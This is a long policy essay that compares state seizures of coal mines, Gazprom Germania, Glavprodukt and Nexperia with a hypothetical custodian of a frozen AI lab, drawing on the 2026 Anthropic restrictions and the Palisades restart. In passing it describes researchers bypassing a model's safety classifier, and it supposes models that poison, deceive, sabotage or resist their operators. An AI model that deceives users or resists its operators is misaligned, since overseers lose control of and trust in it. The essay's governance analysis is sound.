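### The coal mines and the miners' welfare fund

In April 1946 about 400,000 American coal miners stopped work. Their union, led by John L. Lewis, wanted the mine owners to pay for a health and welfare fund, and the owners refused. Coal then heated most homes and powered most railways. In May President Harry Truman seized the soft-coal mines under wartime powers, as the Russell Sage Foundation's *The miners' case and the public interest* recounts. Those powers came from a 1943 law, still in force, on strikes at plants and mines needed for the war.

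Interior Secretary Julius Krug became the mines' operator. He left the companies' managers in place, and federal rules left the earnings and liabilities with the companies. But Krug could now sign a labour contract without the owners' consent, and on 29 May he and Lewis signed what became known as the Krug–Lewis agreement. It raised pay by 18.5 cents an hour, brought in a federal safety code and created a welfare and retirement fund, paid for by a levy of 5 cents on each ton of coal. The country mined about 530 million tons of soft coal in 1946, so a full year's levy would have raised

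$0.05 × 530 million ≈ $27 million.

None of that would come from the federal budget.

The miners went back to work, but in November Lewis declared the contract over and they walked out again. This time the government got an injunction against the strike, and a judge fined the union heavily for ignoring it. A 1932 law barred federal courts from issuing such injunctions in most labour disputes, but the Supreme Court held in 1947 that it did not apply when the government was the employer. Control of the mines had let the government offer the miners more than the owners would in May, and then get an injunction in November that the owners could not have obtained.

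The agreement applied only while the government held the mines, which it did for thirteen months, until the wartime law expired on 30 June 1947. The owners could then have dropped the fund, but they faced the same union, whose members now expected one. Their contract with Lewis, signed in July, doubled the levy to 10 cents a ton, and by 1950 it was 30 cents. As late as 1992, Congress passed a law to settle which coal companies had to pay for retired miners' health care.

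Krug's concession served the seizure's purpose of getting coal moving, so it is hard to call it repurposing. Lewis might also have won a fund from the owners within a few years anyway. Even so, a custodian who held the mines for little more than a year settled a question the owners had been fighting over, and they were still paying for the result long after he left.

### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania, the German arm of Russia's state gas company, traded gas and had interests in pipelines. It could store about 6 billion cubic metres of gas in Germany and Austria, according to Enerdata's *Germany's energy regulator takes over Gazprom Germania*. In the spring of 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, its parent tried to pass it to two obscure Russian companies. The transfer lacked the German economy ministry's approval, which buyers from outside the EU needed to acquire critical infrastructure,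 but the new shareholder still ordered the company's liquidation.

On 4 April, the ministry used foreign trade law to make the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, trustee of the shares until 30 September. The law firm Raue explains in *GAZPROM Germania under state control* that this gave the regulator all the powers of a sole shareholder. The ministry said the purpose was to continue the business and secure the gas supply (BMWK, 2022). Four days later, the trustee decided that the company would give full power of attorney to Egbert Laege, a former gas executive (Bundesnetzagentur, 2022).

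The most urgent job was to fill gas storage before winter. The company's site at Rehden, one of the largest in western Europe, was almost empty. Eckert, Steitz and Käckenhoff reported in *Gazprom Germania trustee says Rehden gas storage unit is being filled* that Laege's team began filling it on 5 May. Germany's total storage went from about a quarter full in early April to full in mid-November. The trustee deserves only part of the credit, because a new law that spring set minimum storage levels and a separate state-backed body also bought large amounts of gas.

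The short mandate made it harder to get gas into storage. Traders store gas in summer and withdraw it in winter, but the trusteeship was due to end just as winter began. Tobias Federico, an analyst who advised the government, told Euronews (2022) that the market would hesitate to store gas without knowing who would own the company. A time limit can therefore protect an owner but make the custodian's job harder.

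Russia imposed sanctions on the company in May and stopped supplying it, so it had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices to honour its contracts. The state development bank, KfW, kept it in business with a credit line that reached €13.8 billion by November. On 14 November the ministry ordered a full change of ownership, and the German state took ownership of the company, by then renamed SEFE. The trusteeship ended on 15 December, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH*. Five days later the European Commission approved €6.3 billion of new public capital. These sums overstate the final cost to taxpayers, since the company can repay a loan and the state can sell its shares.

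Germany had taken custody of the company to secure the gas supply, so using it to fill storage was not repurposing either. Nationalisation was a larger step, but by then the state was paying to keep the company in business and did not want to return it to Gazprom.

Germany instead made the Bundesnetzagentur trustee of the local subsidiaries of Rosneft, a Russian oil company, in September 2022. Like the custody of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the trusteeship was meant to be temporary but has become open-ended. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management* records several extensions, the latest of which was granted in February 2026 for an unlimited period.

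### Glavprodukt

Glavprodukt is Russia's largest producer of canned food. Leonid Smirnov, a businessman based in Los Angeles, owns it through an American company. In October 2024 President Vladimir Putin placed Glavprodukt under temporary state management, using a 2023 decree aimed at owners from countries that Russia considers unfriendly. The federal property agency, Rosimushchestvo, took control.

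In a letter obtained by Reuters, the new managers of a seized US-owned food company told Russia's prosecutor general that the seizure was necessary for stable production, including future supplies to the national guard and the defence ministry, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Moscow plans to use seized US-owned company to feed Russian army* (2025). A person familiar with the company told Reuters that it had never supplied the military before, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Supply Army Using Seized U.S. Food Company* (2025).

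The letter is evidence of a plan but doesn't show that any deliveries took place. Its writers also got their jobs through the seizure they were defending. Polskie Radio, summarising Reuters, reports that Rosimushchestvo appointed them at the request of Druzhba Narodov, a food supplier that was once the national guard's only contractor. Smirnov calls the affair a "corporate raid". Prosecutors accuse him of moving 1.38 billion roubles, about $17 million, out of the country. The Insider reported that when prosecutors sued his American company in March 2025, the court papers listed Druzhba Narodov as a third party.

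If Smirnov is right, military supply was a pretext for handing a profitable company to a rival, whereas the managers' account suggests that the state had a use for the factory that its owner had not pursued. Both accounts could be partly true, because a contractor that wants to sell food to the national guard gains from controlling a cannery.

The company went from moderate profits before the seizure to net losses under its new managers, according to a later report in The Moscow Times that cited company records obtained by Reuters. Sales fell sharply but the factories produced as much as before, which left the company with a surplus of canned food. A custodian whose task is to keep production stable can do so and still lose money on unsold goods.

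In July 2025, nine months into the temporary management, the state still ran Glavprodukt. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that the company's treatment would be part of talks on resetting relations with Russia.

### The order at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. In June 2025 US officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, kept his job, according to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Dutch officials deny acting under American pressure.

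On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The Act lets a minister give a company orders if he judges them necessary to keep goods available "in preparation for emergencies". In written questions published by the lower house, members of parliament asked him which emergency he meant (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

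Karremans gave his reasons in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). He wrote that Zhang was moving equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company of his own and planned to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites. For one year, Nexperia needed the government's approval to move parts of the business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions (Saha, *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*, 2025). Karremans insisted that this was not a takeover. He could block harmful decisions, but ordinary production had to continue.

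A court appointed Nexperia's custodians. On 1 October several of the company's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which deals with disputes inside companies. The judges suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The government says it had no part in that decision.

Neither the minister nor the court controlled Nexperia's whole production line. Karremans could stop machines from leaving Europe, but he couldn't make the company's plant in Dongguan, in southern China, ship chips. Nexperia makes silicon wafers mostly in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where other plants cut them into chips, package them and test them. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply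 Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). On 4 October China began requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers ran short, and Honda and Nissan cut production, as Al Jazeera's *The Netherlands suspends takeover of Nexperia, easing tensions with China* (2025) reported.

The United States and China announced a deal on 1 November that included resuming chip exports. On 19 November, 50 days after issuing the order, Karremans suspended it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) quotes him calling the suspension "a constructive step" after China's "show of goodwill". He gave up less than it seemed, because Zhang was still suspended and the administrator still held the shares. Nexperia also still had to tell him about any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites.

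### The court's custody continues

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept its own measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* lists a carelessly handled conflict of interest among the reasons and says the minister's order played no role. Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares but has lost its voting majority while the case lasts. Wingtech and others challenged the original intervention before the Dutch Supreme Court, whose advocate general advised in June that the Enterprise Chamber had acted on sound legal grounds (Drimble's *Advocaat-generaal* (2026)).

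Wingtech and Nexperia have sued each other in two countries. In May, Wingtech sued in a Dongguan court for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). In August, that court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and its own former Chinese arm (Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia eist 2 miljard dollar van Wingtech in rechtszaken* (2026)).

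On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China. The judges also confirmed that the court-appointed officials may look for a long-term solution, and the officials will now ask investors whether they want a majority or minority stake. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest, which it calls "expropriation". The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate anyone or preparing to sell a majority stake.

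They also say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company, because several countries are introducing export controls and other policies that could affect it. That may be correct, and protecting the company is their job, but the case started for a different reason, a director's conflict of interest. Judges can finish examining that, whereas rivalry between governments could justify keeping control from Wingtech for many years.

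The dispute has been expensive for both Nexperia and Wingtech. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in late 2025 and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). That is almost three times its operating income for the year before those losses, although its revenue barely fell. Wingtech's revenue dropped by 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

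Karremans wanted to preserve the mutual dependence between Nexperia's European and Asian plants because he thought it made supply safer. But a year later that dependence was disappearing. The Chinese side had found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant, and the Nijmegen headquarters was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Karremans's intervention probably did help to keep wafer production in Europe, if he described Zhang's plans accurately.

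### Who could interrupt the supply?

In these cases, the more a government needed a seized firm's output, the more it conceded to whoever could stop it, unless it could buy from someone else. In 1946 the United States could not manage for long without coal, which only the miners could dig, so Krug persuaded them to return to work by agreeing to a levy on the coal companies. Germany needed gas before winter and Russia could withhold it, so the trustee bought replacement gas at almost any price, and the bill helped turn a six-month trusteeship into state ownership. The Netherlands and its neighbours needed chips that China could hold back. Neither money nor a levy would have released them, so Karremans offered to suspend his own order.

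Russia depended much less on Glavprodukt, which had never fed its army. Nobody could extract concessions by threatening to stop the canning lines, but the managers also had little reason to run the company well. If Laege had left Rehden empty, Germans would have felt the shortage by January. The Russian state did not need Glavprodukt's unsold tins, so the managers could lose money for months, and perhaps serve a rival supplier's interests, without creating a crisis.

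Dependence also made it harder to give a firm back. Germany would not return its gas storage to Gazprom, and the officials at Nexperia resist returning control to Wingtech, because both fear for the supply. Truman could return the mines because he had never doubted that the owners would produce coal. The owners had only failed to agree on terms with the miners, and Krug had by then agreed on terms for them.

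## Would a custodian of a frozen AI lab be pressed to restart its models?

No government has taken an AI lab into custody, so the evidence is indirect. The most useful evidence comes from 2026, when the US government twice acted against models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic's managers stayed in charge both times. In February, after a contract dispute, the government told its agencies to stop using Claude, which took the armed forces about seven months. In June, the government restricted two new Anthropic models on national security grounds, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

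### Why the Pentagon could not stop at once

Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, after the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but he gave the Pentagon six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that normally applies to foreign adversaries and could stop military contractors from working with the company.

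O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. So he was pressing the company to keep Claude working for the armed forces while ending the government's business with it.

The United States attacked Iran that weekend. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that two sources confirmed the military used Claude for the attack and was still using it days later. The Pentagon did not say exactly how the military used it. The software company Palantir had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which analyses classified data and helps commanders find and rank targets. McNamee, citing The Washington Post, reports that the military planned to keep using Claude until a replacement was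 ready.

The Pentagon depended on Claude because, until early 2026, it had authorised no other AI model for classified work. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, describes how the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, came to see this dependence as a problem. In January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael took it as a sign that the military might lose access, and worried that the software could refuse to work during the next operation.

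Early estimates of the time needed to replace Claude started at three months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing Claude in the Iran operations. Engineers had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any new model had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified data. Scientific American quotes one description of software changes at the Pentagon as "excruciating", with even Microsoft Office taking months to install.

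By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says military use ended more than a month after the deadline. On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no effect on operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, says the replacements were models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The Pentagon did finish the change, but Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make it sound easy, since Michael had taken one side in the dispute and Palantir sells Maven.

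Courts split over the Pentagon's wider penalties against Anthropic, but neither made it keep Claude. On 27 August, district judge Rita Lin struck down the blacklisting but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

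The February order was not a response to danger. The Pentagon complained that Claude came with too many restrictions, so the episode can't show how officials would treat a model they feared. It is better evidence of how much the military depended on Claude. The president and the defence secretary both wanted the military to stop using it, yet stopping still took seven months. A custodian who switched off a lab's models overnight would cut off the armed forces immediately, and could expect them to ask for a restart by the next day.

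Other parts of the government soon wanted more from Anthropic. In April the company was giving selected organisations access to Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Seven weeks after Trump's ban, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the Energy and Treasury departments could use Mythos to find where the electricity grid and the financial system were open to attack. A White House email that month, quoted in the Miami Herald, discussed safeguards needed before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". By June the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

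### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved its release.

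Officials then changed their minds and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic refused, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

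Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Two worries seem to have prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. Officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A better safeguard on Fable 5 could address the first worry, but not the worry about Anthropic's partners.

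On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the affair a misunderstanding. The company said the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It later reported that several weaker models, including some from rivals, had done so in its tests. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position and asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot fully judge who was right.

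#### The repair and the promises

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests. Anthropic deliberately sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. If a user finds a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers, it is then more likely to let through one of these requests than a dangerous one.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the method in Amazon's report. It blocked that method in more than 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

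The repair is unlikely to have been the only reason for the government's change of heart. Anthropic says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the old ones, the new classifier closed a small gap. But Anthropic also promised the government a good deal:

- earlier access to new models, and to their safeguards, for testing before release;
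- quick warnings about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help with a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

After the dispute, the government had more influence over future models than it had on 12 June. Anthropic also had reasons to settle. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, it was preparing to go public, and Bove thought open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the listing.

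#### Who got the models back first

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again, calling them "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could choose who received it.

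Fable 5 took a few days longer to return. On 29 June, Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet cleared it. The Commerce Department ended the controls the next day, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

Customers had noticed its absence at once. Capacity describes automated jobs that froze halfway through and companies that switched to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. The payments company Stripe had been using Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers over two months without AI. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised firms that wanted to obey the order to trace every internal tool that might send a request to the banned models and find out which foreign employees used each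 one. The State of AI reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown before the G7 as a warning about relying on American technology.

### Where pressure would come from

If a custodian froze a lab because its model was good at hacking, some of the first people to ask for the model back would be those responsible for defending against hacking. The skill that makes such a model dangerous to an electricity company is also what the company needs to find its own weak points. The Energy and Treasury departments had reason to want Mythos because of what it could do in the wrong hands. Many other dangerous assets are useful in spite of the danger, as Ilva was for its steel despite its fumes.

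Rivalry with China would add to the pressure, though it was also the reason for the June order. Officials who fear that China will steal or misuse a model have grounds to keep it off, while those who fear that China will build a better one have grounds to turn it back on. The same government is likely to contain both, and which group prevails may depend on the latest news from Beijing. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that sudden American restrictions make Chinese models more attractive to foreign customers, since anyone can download many of them and Washington can't switch them off.

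Shareholders would have a great deal of money at stake. After Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026, investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Suppose the state froze a company of that size, and restarting its models would bring back only a tenth of the value, or $175 billion. Lobbying that raised the chance of a restart by one percentage point would then be worth

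0.01 × $175 billion = $1.75 billion

to the shareholders. Few causes in Washington have that much money behind them.

The custodian would also have bills to pay. The leading labs have signed contracts for computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, on the assumption that their sales will keep growing. A frozen lab would still owe this money but earn nothing from its models. For much the same reason, Tokyo Electric Power's managers repeatedly relied on restarting idle reactors in their recovery plans, and a custodian without public funding would be tempted to plan on restarting the lab's models.

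Restarting a model would also be easy. Unlike a blast furnace, model weights are not damaged by sitting idle. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the day after the controls ended, and any engineer with the files and enough chips could do the same for another stopped model. The chips may be harder to get back than the files, since a data centre's owner would want to lease them to someone else during a long freeze. Even so, supporters of a restart would face no deadline, and opponents could not argue that the asset was already ruined.

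### Why the pressure might fade

The Pentagon's experience with Claude also supports the opposite view. Seven months after Trump's order, the Pentagon was using four other suppliers, and Michael said that some users liked the newer models better. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals were calling small AI companies within six weeks of the ban. Businesses moved even faster in June. When one lab stops, its rivals have good reason to take its customers and make switching easy, and they would also have reason to lobby against a restart.

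Commercial partners don't always want a model to keep running, either. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, yet its researchers found the flaw and the company reportedly warned officials about it.

How much officials want a model back should also depend on why it is dangerous. In June they feared that the wrong people would use the model, and giving it only to trusted organisations is a sensible response to that. This restriction would not help if the model itself deceived its users or acted against their instructions, however trustworthy they were. Michael worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it misled the military. Someone with that worry would be unlikely to ask for a model that had already been caught sabotaging its work.

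This reassurance depends on officials believing the evidence. The damage to the melted reactors at Fukushima is obvious, but an AI model could behave well for thousands of hours and badly in a few laboratory tests. Agencies that found the model useful might then doubt the tests.

Anthropic repaired the reported flaw before the June restart, which counts against the view that pressure brought the models back. The government stopped the models, examined the problem with the company, let selected users back and then reopened the models to everyone, as a careful safety agency might have done. Anthropic also says the danger was small from the start. If so, a quick return was reasonable. The experts' letter, the angry customers and the coming share sale may all have hurried officials, but no public evidence shows that they were decisive.

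The repair took two weeks because the problem was in a filter around the model. A custodian might freeze a lab because of something in the model itself, such as a tendency to resist its operators, that nobody might know how to remove. Pressure to restart the model would then have much longer to build, and the custodian would have no repair to justify restarting it.

### Could the state run a seized lab?

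The Cairo Review essay predicts that the United States will gain control of AI labs gradually, which it calls "soft nationalization". Officials would first demand information and test models before release, then attach conditions to particular releases and customers. Next, they would bring labs into classified work and direct some of their computing power. They would seize labs only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. The essay suggests four developments that could push the government further along this path: a model with an alarming new ability, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

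The events of 2026 fit this description well. In June the government controlled who could use two models, though it owned no shares and had appointed no directors. If it can do that, it has less need to take custody of a whole company. A "freeze" might instead be an export restriction that officials lift when they are satisfied. Restarting would then be easier than under a custodian, since one letter from a cabinet secretary would be enough. The officials who wrote the letter might also work alongside the agencies that wanted the model.

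One objection to the gradual view is that it assumes a fairly calm government. On that view, officials would avoid seizure because taking over a huge private company would be expensive and legally difficult. Those obstacles would look small to a president who believed a lab was about to lose control of a superhuman machine. A lab would be frozen only if someone in power were that frightened, at least on the day of the seizure.

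In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a leading lab, doubts that the state could keep a seized lab at the forefront of the field. The post argues that a lab's value lies largely in the unwritten knowledge of a small number of researchers, who can resign at any time and in many cases are rich enough not to need the job. In the takeover it imagines, people stop working late and a few senior safety researchers leave. Managers have to reorganise teams, investors lose confidence, and the government props the company up in return for board seats. The state ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind its competitors.

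The scenario is a thought experiment, but its starting point is plausible. Money and equipment were evidently not enough for Meta to catch up with the best American labs. As jhallard points out, Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and was still behind in early 2026.

The argument is weaker for a frozen lab than for one the state wants to keep competitive. A custodian who only wanted to run an existing model would need people who could operate the software and fix it when it broke, and many engineers outside the lab could learn to do that. Losing the best researchers would matter much more if the custodian wanted to improve the model or train its successor.

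The senior safety researchers whom jhallard expects to leave first are the people most likely to understand what is wrong with the frozen model, so losing them would also make it harder to repair. Their departure could keep a careful custodian from restarting the model, but a less careful one might restart it with nobody left at the lab to object.

### If every leading lab is frozen

Much of the case against pressure assumes that rival models are available. An agency gains from a restart only as far as the frozen model is better than its next best option. Write v for what the model is worth to the agency each month, s for the value of the best substitute, and D for the harm that officials expect from a month of use. A restart looks worthwhile to them when

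v − s > D.

Suppose the frozen model is worth $100 million a month to an agency, and officials put the expected harm at $30 million. The figures in this example are invented, but the example follows events at the Pentagon and then extends them to a wider freeze.

| Situation | Value of best substitute | Gain from restart | Does a restart look worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab frozen, first weeks | $20 million | $80 million | Yes |
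| One lab frozen, rivals' models in place | $95 million | $5 million | No |
| All leading US labs frozen | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |

If only one lab is frozen, the risk of a restart is highest at first and falls as the agency moves to other suppliers. A custodian who holds out for the first six months or so may find the job much easier afterwards. But if all the leading labs are frozen, the agency has to use older or freely available models, so it would still have much to gain from a restart.

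A wider freeze would also change who lobbies for a restart. OpenAI and Google would profit if the state froze Anthropic alone, but if it froze all three, they would probably all want a restart. Their investors, chip suppliers and customers would join them. The companies would still compete to restart first, and a lab that claimed to have fixed its models could ask to restart alone. If it succeeded, the others would demand equal treatment.

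Competition with China would also be a stronger argument for restarting if all the American labs were frozen. In early 2026 jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months. If that was right and Chinese labs kept up their pace, they would match the frozen American models in about seven months and then pass them. This would not follow from freezing one American lab, because the others would carry on. An agreement that also stopped the Chinese labs would remove much of the argument, if each government believed the other was keeping to it.

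Two things would help the custodian. A government would probably freeze a whole industry only if it had strong evidence of danger, so D in the formula should be higher. At an expected harm of $60 million a month, even the last row of the table would no longer support a restart. Researchers would also have fewer places to go, since the obvious American employers would all be frozen. That would help keep together the people who understand the models, although some would move abroad.

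### Four restarts, and how likely each is

Heavy pressure does not mean that a restart will happen. Somebody with authority has to agree to it, and officials can refuse for a long time, as Japan's nuclear regulator did. But a custodian has to refuse every request, while supporters of a restart need to win only once. Suppose the chance that they succeed is just 3% in any month. The chance that the freeze lasts two years is then

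0.97²⁴ ≈ 48%.

This treats each month as independent, which is too simple. An official who has refused several times may find it easier to refuse again, and an ageing model attracts less interest. Even so, pressure that is very unlikely to succeed in any given month can still succeed eventually. The odds also vary greatly with the kind of restart.

*Internal use* is the most likely kind of restart and the hardest for outsiders to notice. It may never have stopped in June. Lutnick's order covered only foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could legally keep running both models. The company could hardly have checked that the new classifier worked with Fable 5 without running Fable 5. A custodian would also need to run the model for tests like this, and staff would want it back for ordinary work. Engineers at leading labs rely on AI to write code, and jhallard recalls reports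 that even xAI employees used Claude for this until Anthropic cut them off. If staff at a frozen lab were already running the model for safety tests, using it to write the testing software would seem like a small step.

*Use by selected agencies* would probably attract the strongest pressure from inside the government. Officials could describe it as defence and limit it to people they trusted. In June, Lutnick approved this form four days before he allowed the public version to return. The pressure is quite likely to succeed when officials mainly fear misuse and have no good substitute. Success should be much less likely when they distrust the model itself, although an agency at war might accept a risk that it would refuse in peacetime. The military kept using Claude against Iran while its leaders were warning that Anthropic might sabotage it.

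*Public service* has the most supporters, but most of them are customers, who would move to rivals within weeks or months if the state froze a single lab. Few would return for an older model. Shareholders would keep asking for a restart, since their money would still be in the company. Public service would be riskier for officials than limited use, because millions of strangers would be looking for ways around the safeguards. A public restart therefore seems unlikely unless officials can point to a repair, as they could in June. It would be more likely if the state froze every leading lab, since customers would have no comparable alternative.

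*New training* would start with less support, but demand for it could grow. jhallard calls a model seized today a "depreciating asset" that would no longer be among the best within a quarter and might trail what hobbyists can run at home within a year. After a long freeze, the old model would be of little use for competing with China, so anyone who wanted the lab to do that would have to ask for a new one. Training it would take far more chips and money than running the old weights, as well as researchers who might have left long before. For now, new training is therefore the hardest kind of restart to carry out, even if a president approves it.

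The shortage of researchers may not last. Every leading lab is trying to automate its own research, and jhallard thinks a lab that depended on 200 irreplaceable people might come to depend on 15 executives and a largely automated research operation. The government has much more experience of managing executives than of keeping unhappy scientists. The frozen model in such a lab might be able to do much of the work of training its successor. A custodian who allowed internal use of the model for research would then be close to allowing new training as well.

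## Which rules could hold a custodian to a shutdown?

The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan is close to running again, even though in 2022 it came under a US rule that looks strong enough to keep a reactor shut down. Once an operator certifies that it has shut a reactor down for good and removed the fuel, the licence no longer allows anyone to run or refuel it.

Palisades is only a partial test for a frozen AI lab. It was privately owned throughout, and its owner chose to close it, so no custodian had to resist anyone.

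### How Palisades reversed a permanent shutdown

1. *The operator gave up the right to run it.* The energy company Entergy stopped the reactor on 20 May 2022, nine years before its licence expired. In June it certified that it had removed all the fuel.
2. *A dismantling firm took over.* Holtec had agreed to buy the plant in order to decommission it, and began limited work.
3. *The new owner changed its mind.* Holtec raised the idea of a restart with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in early 2023. By May 2024 it had filed six requests, including one for an exemption from the ban.
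4. *The government lent money.* In September 2024 the Biden administration finalised a loan guarantee of up to $1.52 billion. Utility Dive reported that two electricity cooperatives would also get about $1.3 billion towards buying the plant's power. The Trump administration kept paying out the loan.
5. *The regulator agreed.* The NRC approved all six requests on 24 July 2025, and they took effect a month later.
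6. *Holtec put fuel back.* Loading began in August 2026 but stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted, and Holtec had to have a special machine built to retrieve it.

*Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that all 204 assemblies were in place by 30 November. The reactor was still off, and Holtec had yet to finish testing its safety systems, bring it up to operating temperature and pressure, start the chain reaction and connect it to the grid. The company once planned to restart it in October 2025. *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year* (Combs, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright has since promised a restart before the end of 2026.

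The NRC explained its decision in *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2025). It found nothing in the rule's history to suggest that the ban was "intended to be irreversible". The certificates were meant to tell the public the operator's plans and to mark when inspections and fees should change. Enforcing the ban would have kept Palisades shut even if Holtec passed every safety review.

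That reading of the rule is sensible, but it exposes two weaknesses that a law for a frozen lab would need to avoid. The agency that enforced the ban could also waive it, and the rule did not identify any lasting danger that a restart would revive. Holtec also still had a reactor to restart because it had not yet dismantled the plant.

### What Congress has considered

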